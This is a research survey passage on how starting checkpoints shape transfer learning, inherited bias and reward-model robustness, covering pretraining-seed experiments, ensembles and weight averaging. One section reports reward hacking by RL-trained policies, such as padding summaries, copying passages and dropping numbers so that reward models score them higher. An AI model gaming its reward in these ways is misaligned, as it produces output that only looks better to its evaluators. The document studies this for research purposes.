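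Their results also weakened a rule of thumb from the STILTs work, that large intermediate datasets are best. When they cut both datasets to 1,000 examples, STS-B was the best intermediate task for six of the 11 classification targets. They suggest that learning to predict a number may transfer better than learning to choose a category. They did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, it would be encouraging for reward models, which also output a number.

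To predict which task would help, they gave each task a numerical profile based on how strongly it depends on each of the model's weights:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one weight and the sum runs over the task's examples. $F_j$ is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect how well the model predicts the labels. Tasks with similar values of $F_j$ across the weights tended to transfer well to each other. With full data, ranking ten classification tasks by similarity to the target put the best intermediate task at position 2.8 on average. Ranking them by size put it at 3.6, and a random order would put it at 5.5. Similarity helps to choose an intermediate task, but it leaves much unexplained. For example, training BERT to label parts of speech greatly improved its answers to reading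 questions that involve arithmetic when it had few such questions to train on.

### Training on many tasks at once

In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) avoided the choice by training on about 50 datasets together, with 4.8 million labelled examples in all. The smaller of their two RoBERTa models improved from 78.7% to 87.8% on RTE. It improved only from 87.6% to 88.1% on MNLI, which has plenty of its own data, and stayed at 91.9% on QQP.

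To find how many datasets the extra training stage needs before it helps, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of the smaller RoBERTa on growing collections, starting with ten datasets, and fine-tuned each version on five tasks. RTE improved at every size. On the other four tasks, small collections lowered the score, and the extra stage began to help only above a threshold. They put this threshold at usually more than 15 datasets, though it varied between roughly 10 and 25 depending on the target task.

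The threshold is approximate, since the collections grew in steps of about six datasets. They also grew in a single order, so the number of datasets changed together with the amount of data and the kinds of task. A different order might have moved the threshold, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a threshold of 15 datasets in other models.

Training on one dataset after another worked worse than mixing several in every update. They also divided each example's loss by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs, because a model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log n$. Without this correction, a task with 50,000 possible outputs would start with a loss about 16 times that of a yes-or-no task and could dominate training.

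Even with all the datasets, some models got worse. BART, another language model, fell from 84.1% to 75.9% at choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, although the mixture included that task.

Developers have since made broad multi-task training routine, and SFT for a chat model usually mixes many kinds of task. This is consistent with the Muppet result, but the threshold may not apply to SFT because SFT trains a model to write responses rather than to classify.

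### When the extra stage does harm

Phang, Calixto and colleagues (2020) report the largest loss in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too*. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on an English intermediate task and then on English examples of a target task, and tested it on the target task in other languages. When the target task was finding names of people, places and organisations, XLM-R averaged 62.8 over 40 languages without intermediate training and 45.4 points lower with intermediate training on QQP.

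The researchers averaged the scores over languages for each of three random seeds and reported the median seed. Two of the seeds had done extremely badly, so the median was a failed run. The figure therefore describes a collapse, and a typical successful run might have lost far less. Three seeds are also too few to measure how often runs collapse. If one run in four failed, as in the film-review experiment with BERT, the median of three would be a failed run about one time in six.

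QQP training also produced some of the largest gains in the same study. On one dataset, it raised accuracy at matching sentences with their translations from 31.0% to 80.5%. The sentence-matching task has no training data, and its test compares the model's internal states directly. This task accounts for nearly all the average benefit of some intermediate tasks. For example, MNLI training raised the average over all nine target tasks by 7.5 points, but lowered the average over the seven tasks with training data by about 0.2 points.

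Mohapatra and Mohapatra (2022), in *The (In)Effectiveness of Intermediate Task Training For Domain Adaptation and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran 18 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Intermediate training lowered accuracy in 12 and raised it in 6. Training on film reviews made all three models 9 to 18 points worse at detecting spam, while training to classify film genres made them 3 to 6 points better at recognising emotions.

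These results are weak evidence about intermediate training in general. The models went through the intermediate data 100 times, versus at most three for BERT and GPT in the STILTs experiments, and the researchers report no repeated runs. Some test sets were also tiny. BERT's improvement from 63% to 67% on French and Spanish film reviews was measured on about 60 reviews, so it amounts to two or three more correct answers.

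### Four explanations for negative transfer

Intermediate training may make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. RoBERTa was pretrained to restore hidden words, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues found signs that intermediate training weakened this skill. They fine-tuned their checkpoints on 25 narrow probing tasks as well as the target tasks. Checkpoints that had become worse at spotting altered words or swapped clauses, which resembles restoring hidden words, also tended to do worse on the target tasks. For some of these probes, the correlation came almost entirely from checkpoints that intermediate training had harmed.

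The multilingual study offers a more direct test, because the researchers also mixed the original pretraining task into the intermediate stage. With this mixture, training on QQP lowered the score on finding names by 0.9 points instead of 45.4, and the score on labelling parts of speech by 2.4 instead of 6.5. But XLM-R can't simply have forgotten its other languages, since the same QQP training made it much better at matching sentences across them. The mixture may have preserved knowledge about individual words or just made training more stable. It didn't consistently improve results for other intermediate tasks.

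Another possible explanation is a mismatch between tasks. This could explain why training on film reviews prepares a model poorly for spam detection, and the task profiles partly support it. But QQP training lowered the multilingual model's score by 4.8 points on another paraphrase recognition task, and SocialIQA and Cosmos QA had opposite effects although both consist of questions about everyday situations. How similar two tasks look to a researcher doesn't reliably predict which features a model will develop from each.

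The starting point matters more when the target dataset is small, whether it helps or hurts. When the target task had at most 1,000 training examples, training BERT on MNLI first raised its accuracy on RTE by 13.7 points but lowered its CoLA score by 10.0. So a lack of target data can make a harmful effect larger, but something else has to cause the harm.

Unstable runs explain many of the largest changes in score. After QQP training, RoBERTa's average on a name-classification probing task fell by 64.9 points, from 97.0, which is close to the 64.7 points it would fall if two of the three runs scored zero and the third was unharmed. Failed runs can also create false gains. Several intermediate tasks seemed to add more than 20 points on a test of whether "a" and "the" had been swapped, largely because runs without intermediate training had failed.

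For small datasets, the STILTs study reported the best of 20 BERT runs, which hides failures, while the RoBERTa study reported the mean of three, which combines failures with ordinary drops in score. A developer training one reward model can usually spot a complete failure and start again. A drop of two or three points in every run is harder to notice and is better evidence of what the checkpoint has passed on.

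### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

A checkpoint may pass on a bias as well as a skill. To test this, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained an image classifier on the altered collection. They then retrained the classifier on other datasets without yellow squares. Adding a square to a test image still often made the classifier answer wrongly. They explain this using a linear classifier. As in Kumar and colleagues' linear network, training never changes the weight on a feature that is absent from every new example.

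The planted bias was strongest when Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer. It was weaker when they trained the whole network, and weaker still with most of the other network designs they tried. They also put yellow squares on the new training images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Training the whole network on these images removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not.

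Some natural biases behave in a similar way. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball". After the classifier was fully retrained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and no tennis-ball category, a circle still pushed its answers towards one category. A circle had no such effect on a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that pretraining had much less influence on text classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed. The classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he". Reducing the gender associations in RoBERTa before fine-tuning left that gap almost unchanged. Even a network with no pretraining had a similar pattern of gaps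 across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

The share of women among each occupation's biographies explained most of the differences. Yet when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women, the pretrained classifier's gaps hardly changed. They point out that the balanced biographies still contain other clues to gender. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, changing the data sometimes reduced bias in a network without pretraining but not in the pretrained one. Pretraining may therefore make a bias harder to remove even when it did not create that bias.

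*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) suggests caution about that conclusion, because a bias that remains after the data is corrected does not have to come from the checkpoint. Its experiments reweighted training examples to weaken links between particular words and labels. RoBERTa remained strongly biased on two of three datasets, but so did networks without pretraining. On the third, only the networks without pretraining showed strong evidence of bias.

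Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much data it takes to remove an inherited bias. They trained an image classifier to tell men from women, so that its features strongly encoded gender, and then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 attributes of faces, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. When fine-tuned on 1,024 images, it showed more gender bias than classifiers with other starting points on four of the 11 attributes. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, or harder to see than gender. The extra bias disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

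Small changes to the data helped too. In one test, 20% of the faces with eye bags were women's, and a classifier built on a publicly available pretrained model wrongly reported eye bags on men 46 percentage points more often than on women. Raising the share of women to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering overall performance. Raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points but slightly lowered performance.

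The studies asked about different situations, and their results are mostly compatible:

| Experiment | Bias in the later training data | Effect of the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares (Salman and colleagues) | None, because the feature never appears | Bias survives, though less with full training |
| Yellow squares added at random (Salman and colleagues) | None, and the examples contradict the old bias | Bias disappears with full training |
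| Occupations (Steed and colleagues) | Strong, and similar to the bias from pretraining | Little difference between checkpoints |
| Face attributes (Wang and Russakovsky) | Varies by attribute | Extra bias fades with more data |

A checkpoint's bias is most likely to last when the later data don't contradict it. If the later data contain the same bias, every checkpoint ends up with it, so comparing checkpoints shows little difference even if pretraining contributed to it. If the later data contradict the bias, it fades, as long as there are enough examples and the layers that carry it can change.

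Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, but Salman and colleagues also found a lasting bias when they froze none. They trained a classifier to predict age from faces in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then retrained the whole network on 10,000 new faces, balanced for age and gender, and it still relied on gender more than a classifier whose earlier training data was balanced. This may be because the task stayed the same, whereas the classifier in the eye-bag experiment had to learn a new one. The network could already predict age fairly well, so most of the new examples may have changed its features little.

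*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that intermediate training aimed at removing a bias can reduce that bias in a later task, even when the later fine-tuning includes no steps to reduce it. Steed and colleagues had little success editing word representations directly. Training on examples can change how the whole network uses a feature, which may be why its effects last longer.

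### What applies to reward models

A reward model has the same form as these classifiers. Preference model pretraining is strictly an intermediate task, since it trains the model on one set of comparisons to prepare it for training on another. The lesson most likely to carry over is that the starting checkpoint matters most where preference data are scarce or uninformative.

The numbers probably don't carry over to current reward models. Switching from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa changed which intermediate tasks helped, and reward models are now often more than ten times larger than either. Their training sets usually contain far more examples than the 4,096 images that were enough for eye bags, but they also have to cover many more features than a set of similar face photographs.

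Preference labels are also noisier than the labels in most classification tasks, where nearly everyone accepts the same answer. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If each labeller matches the majority view independently and at the same rate, that rate is about 84%, and each label carries roughly a third of the information in a perfectly reliable one. Correcting an inherited bias could then take about three times as many examples. But noise might also weaken the checkpoint's influence, since small networks relied less on their easiest feature when every feature was a weak predictor.

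The biggest difference between these classifiers and reward models is how people use them. The experiments tested classifiers on fixed sets of examples, where a bias towards yellow squares has no effect if no image contains one. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can exploit an inherited bias of this kind, so a bias that barely affected test accuracy could appear in most of the policy's responses.

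## Experiments that change only the pretraining seed

Two checkpoints trained on different intermediate tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A cleaner experiment is to pretrain the same model several times and change only the pretraining seed, the random number that sets the model's first weights and the order or sample of its pretraining text. The source of the text, the architecture and the training method stay the same. If the finished models still differ consistently, the cause is chance during pretraining. Such experiments are rare because they repeat the most expensive stage of training, and the largest models in the experiments below have 3 billion parameters.

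### Twenty-five versions of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models that differ only in their pretraining seed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a sentence-implication task, the models were very similar. Two models gave the same answer on 93.6% of test examples when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and on 90.1% when their pretraining seeds differed too.

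The gap was wider on HANS, a test of MNLI models that includes sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer was paid by the actor" does not imply "The lawyer paid the actor". On such pairs, agreement was 88.3% with a shared pretraining seed and 81.9% without one, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points from seed to seed.

Gender bias varied even more between seeds. Sellam and colleagues trained a small network on top of each BERT model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was steady, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. They also measured the correlation between US employment statistics and each model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she", which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that spread came from training the small network, so they retrained it 25 times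 for each of five pretraining seeds. The averages still differed, with one seed at 0.37 and another at 0.57.

BERT's own weights stayed frozen in the pronoun experiment, so later training could not change the features behind the bias. The HANS experiment is closer to reward model training because its fine-tuning could change the whole network.

### Reward models from five pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the same kind of experiment on reward models. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). No run used all of the available web text, so each seed also gave its model a different sample of it. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different fine-tuning seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and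 size.

Two of the tasks used ordinary preference data, one with comparisons of Reddit post summaries and the other with Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons. In the third, the reward model judged whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article, and it learned from individually labelled examples rather than comparisons.

On held-out data of the familiar kind, the 25 models were nearly equal. The table gives their mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation:

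| Size | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

These figures alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one seed to another. But when the models picked the best of 16 responses from a policy, they often picked different ones. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which two reward models made the same choice. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

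| Size | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Models from different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time in every case. Models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds still disagreed on 30% to 45% of prompts. Changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement in the largest models, at 17 percentage points on summaries and 11 on helpfulness. This was mostly because models with a shared pretraining seed agreed less as they grew, not because models with different seeds agreed much more. It is hard to predict from three model sizes what would happen in a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

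Disagreement about the top choice could be harmless if several of the 16 responses were almost equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the scores. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. The gain over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by models with the same seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with different seeds.

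Bai and colleagues checked their reward model against a second one from the same pretraining, and these figures suggest how much that check could miss. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, the ranker's scores exceeded those of the same-seed models by 0.25 and those of the different-seed models by 0.53. A check with a same-seed model would therefore have found less than half of the discrepancy, and only about a quarter among the smallest models. Even 0.53 may understate the discrepancy, because all the models were trained on the same preference data and can share errors from it.

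Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the summary task with reinforcement learning. At intervals during training, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The pairs agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed less than pairs that shared one.

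The two-feature example showed the same pattern, which machine learning researchers call underspecification. The training data and method allow many solutions that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data.

### Ensembles and the problem of a shared start

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should cancel some of the mistakes. A group of models whose scores a developer combines is an ensemble. How much it helps depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose that each of $M$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

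$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging five models removes 40% of the variance if the correlation is 0.5, but only 16% if it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging can't remove more than 20%, however many models are used.

In an early test with reward models, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement between members of an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, so that people would label only the most informative comparisons. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, but the members differed in the random start of the reward head and in which comparisons they trained on. The ensemble chose 4,096 comparisons of summaries for labelling, one from each random batch of 16. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

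To find out why, they replaced the human labellers with a reward model trained on all the data. They treated its probabilities as the truth, so they could calculate exactly how wrong the ensemble was on each pair. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and reached its highest value, 0.36, for an ensemble of 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error, and on many pairs the members agreed with one another but were wrong.

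Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its starting point, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, but did not try it. They also noted that they had tested only one task, where random selection may be hard to beat.

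Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suggestion with their five pretraining seeds. They compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with five fine-tuning seeds on a single pretrained model and one with five pretraining seeds. Each member's zero point is arbitrary, which would make a median or minimum across members meaningless, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

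In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, a still larger T5 reward model judged how often the chosen response beat an ordinary response from the same policy:

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On summaries, changing the pretraining seed added more than the ordinary ensemble did, but on helpfulness it added less. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also judged the ensemble of pretraining seeds better on summaries. On helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models.

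The starting checkpoint mattered much more when policies were optimised strongly against weak reward models. The next table gives the larger judge's scores for helpfulness policies trained against the smallest reward models as the KL penalty became weaker.

| Strength of the KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
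| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, policies trained against a single reward model, an ensemble built from one pretrained model, and an ensemble of pretraining seeds scored almost equally. With the weakest penalty, the first two learned to exploit the reward, and their responses scored far worse. The policy trained against the ensemble of pretraining seeds lost some quality but avoided most of the collapse. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same weak penalty caused no collapse, and the scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. Larger reward models were generally harder to exploit, so the choice of ensemble made less difference.

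### Reward hacks that all five seeds shared

Some reward hacking survived every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the original policy's responses and the preference data, and found five:

- After training for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists. In the preference data, only about 8% were, among chosen and rejected responses alike.
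- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- They also copied longer passages from the post, with the longest copied passage doubling in length.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also left out most numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Policies trained against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds did all of these things, because all five models scored the changes as improvements. On factual consistency, ensembles hardly helped, and both kinds did about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model on this task rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

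Their general explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but poorly on responses far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a policy toward those distant responses, where all the members may extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction. For instance, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data became a strong preference for length in every model.

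The result for lists is harder to explain, because lists were no more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. The members shared the same preference data, architecture and source of pretraining text. Any of these could be responsible, and changing only the pretraining seed cannot show which.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one model of the ordinary size. The models are fine-tuned with different data orders and slightly different settings. In a variant called Baklava, they also start from different checkpoints from one SFT run, such as those saved after 8,000 and 12,000 steps.

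Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally gives a useless network, because each arranges its features differently. It works in WARM because all the models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. WARM therefore cannot combine models with different pretraining seeds. Its variety has to come from models fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, the kind of models that Gleave and Irving found too similar.

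Within that limit, the method did well on Reddit summaries, where a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was a large language model that had also labelled the training data, so the figure reflects how that model rated the summaries, not how much people would like them. The runs also differed in several ways at once, so the result does not show how much the different SFT starting points contributed.

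Ramé and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why averaging weights can beat averaging scores. Suppose each fine-tuning run has a probability $p$ of using a certain feature. In an ensemble that averages many runs' scores, the feature's effect is proportional to $p$. Averaging the runs' weights makes it proportional to $p^2$, because the feature has to survive in both layers of the network. If half the runs pick up an accidental pattern, the pattern keeps half its effect in the ensemble and a quarter in the weight-averaged model. In line with this, when they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble.

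Under the same theory, if the starting checkpoint makes a feature so easy to use that every run uses it, then $p$ is 1 and both methods keep this inherited bias in full. Ramé and colleagues similarly argue that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

### What differs inside the models

None of these reward model experiments shows what a pretraining seed changes inside a model to make it generalise better or worse. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this question in much smaller models with a synthetic task. The task involves geometry rather than preferences, so the results can only suggest what might happen in a reward model.

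Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, without its coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements. Only the seeds differed between models. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

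The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, so random guessing would score 0.06. Only 62 of the 278 models scored above 0.205, the level that Yang and Park treated as evidence of real generalisation. The median model scored 0.89 on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and models that failed the mixed test often did just as well on these questions as those that passed it.

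Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalise well. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best at generalising. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 73.6% of the variance in a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning runs each. Yang and Park also took ten models and paired the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. Neither a good model's initial weights nor its data order reliably produced another good model, so the advantage came from the combination of the two.

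They then tried to move the advantage from one model to another. They took a model that generalised well as the teacher and one that generalised badly as the recipient, and trained the recipient on ordinary pretraining text with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| h_5(x; \theta) - h_5(x; \theta_{\text{teacher}}) \right\|^2$$

$h_5$ is the internal state after the fifth layer, so the loss pulls the recipient's representation towards the teacher's. They kept this loss on during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 0.28 and 0.27 for two recipients. When they instead trained the recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, accuracy stayed at 0.07. Pulling a recipient towards its own original state did not help much either, so keeping the representation stable does not fully explain the gain.

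The comparison with copying outputs has a weakness. Teacher and recipient already agreed on the most likely next token 81% of the time before any copying, and copying raised this only to 83% or 84%, so the recipient had little left to learn from the outputs. But the high initial agreement also supports the main finding, because it shows that two models can produce nearly the same text while their internal states prepare them very differently for the next stage of training.

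Other results support a causal role for the representation. When Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates to the model's internal state throughout training, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when they supplied the coordinates of the wrong cities. When they copied the representations of 274 different teachers into one recipient, better teachers generally produced a better recipient (correlation 0.70).

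A repeat of the copying experiment used Pythia, a family of real language models with ten public pretraining seeds at each of the two sizes used here. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country each city was in. It also directly gave the country where 240 of the people lived, and the models were tested on the countries of the other 160. At 160 million parameters, the weakest seed scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.256 when its tenth layer was pulled towards its own original state, as a control, and 0.403 when that layer was pulled towards a strong seed's state. At 410 million parameters, copying from a strong seed in this way beat the control in 22 of the 24 settings that used deep layers. Copying early layers added little or nothing.

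A reward head takes the last layer's internal state as input, so a similar mechanism could explain why T5 models with equal accuracy chose different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare their models' internal states, so this explanation is a guess. Preference data also differ from geometry questions, which have exact answers. People disagree on some prompts, so a reward model that generalises differently from another is not necessarily worse.

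### Separating chance from content

Seed experiments give strong evidence that the starting checkpoint affects a reward model's robustness, since nothing else changed. They probably understate how much the checkpoint can matter in practice, because five T5 models trained on samples of the same text are more alike than a Llama model and a Gemma model.

Seed experiments can't show which part of the pretraining text produces which preference, because every model is trained on the same text. That requires changing the text and keeping everything else fixed, preferably with several seeds. Sellam and colleagues did this for the gender bias in their BERT models. They trained each of the 25 models a little further on text with "he", "she" and similar pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation with employment statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy hardly changed. Pretraining 25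 new models on the altered text from the beginning gave an average of 0.19, but the further drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The change of text lowered the correlation by 0.16, but the two seeds that Sellam and colleagues examined most closely differed by 0.20 with no change of text. If they had compared one ordinary model with one altered model from another seed, chance could have hidden or reversed the effect. Most comparisons of reward models built on different checkpoints have only one pretraining run of each kind, so part of any measured difference may come from chance variation between runs.

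## Comparisons of reward models built on different checkpoints

Developers usually choose among released checkpoints, since they can seldom choose a pretraining seed. They might choose between a Llama model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, or between the SFT and finished versions of the same model. Several teams have compared these options by starting a reward model from each checkpoint and training them all on the same preference data.

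In an early comparison, OpenAI reported similar results for reward models that started from plain GPT-3, from an SFT model, and from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including MNLI. The final InstructGPT reward model started from the last of these, which the team said was mostly for historical reasons. They published no figures for the comparison. They also had a lot of preference data, since their rankings for 33,000 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. Reward models with similar results could still disagree in the way Eisenstein and colleagues found among T5 models with equal accuracy.

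### Forty chat models and one small dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared reward models built on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each one on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-annotated pairs of responses, trying ten learning rates and keeping the version that did best on validation data. They tested these reward models on RewardBench, where about half of the 30 leading entries were built on Llama 3 models.

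Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size reportedly improves the score by up to 14%. This figure matches the largest gap in percentage points, between Google's Gemma 2 2B at 69.9 and Llama 3.2 1B at 55.6, but the Gemma model has twice as many parameters. A fairer comparison, between Qwen2.5 3B at 70.5 and Llama 3.2 3B at 56.9, gives nearly the same gap. Among models with more than 6 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 7B reached 76.1 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.7.

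All of these reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained a second set on the ratings that HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response for five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. These regression reward models predict the ratings directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| W h(x, y) - s \right\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the list of ratings, $h$ is the internal state, and $W$ is a small new layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings, with weights chosen to rank as many validation pairs correctly as possible.

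With this method, the gap between the two 3B models shrank from 13.6 points to 3.1. Some rankings also reversed. Llama 3.1 8B beat the older Llama 3 8B by 7.8 points with the Bradley–Terry loss but trailed it by 1.1 with ratings. Falcon3 10B had one of the lower scores with the Bradley–Terry loss (57.7) and one of the highest with ratings (85.9). Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, and concluded that regression depends less on the quality of the base model. The 14-point gains therefore probably reflect, in part, how well each checkpoint can be trained with a difficult loss on few examples, and are not a fixed measure of how much it has learned about good responses.

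### Predicting which checkpoint will work

Training 40 reward models takes a lot of compute, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for ways to choose a checkpoint with less. They compared the reward models' scores with the underlying chat models' results on 33 ordinary benchmarks. Several benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the reward models' scores, and the highest was for ANLI, a deliberately difficult relative of MNLI. But even a high correlation often didn't identify the top few checkpoints.

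A statistical model combined scores on two coding tests, a toxicity test and an instruction-following test with the number of parameters. On average, its predicted top five to ten checkpoints overlapped with the true ones by 18% more than those of the best single benchmark. This figure is probably too high, because the final model was fitted to the same 40 checkpoints whose order it then predicted.

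They also tried to estimate what each model had read in pretraining. They took a million documents from five sources, including GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and calculated the average log-probability that each model gave to the tokens at the start of a document:

$$S(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Adding the averages for the five sources to the statistical model reduced its mean error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that pretraining data affect the finished reward model, since a model can also give a high probability to a document it has never seen if it is good at predicting that kind of text.

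### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

The Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints can be compared more closely because they share a pretraining run. After SFT, Tülu 3 goes through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right.

Malik and colleagues used the same checkpoints in a set of 120 reward models, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They had two preference datasets, a Tülu set of 270,000 pairs and a Skywork set of 80,000, and the scores in the last column come from training on both:

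| Starting checkpoint | HelpSteer2 ratings, tested on RewardBench | HelpSteer2 comparisons, tested on RewardBench | About 350,000 comparisons, tested on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 72.9 | not reported | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 58.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

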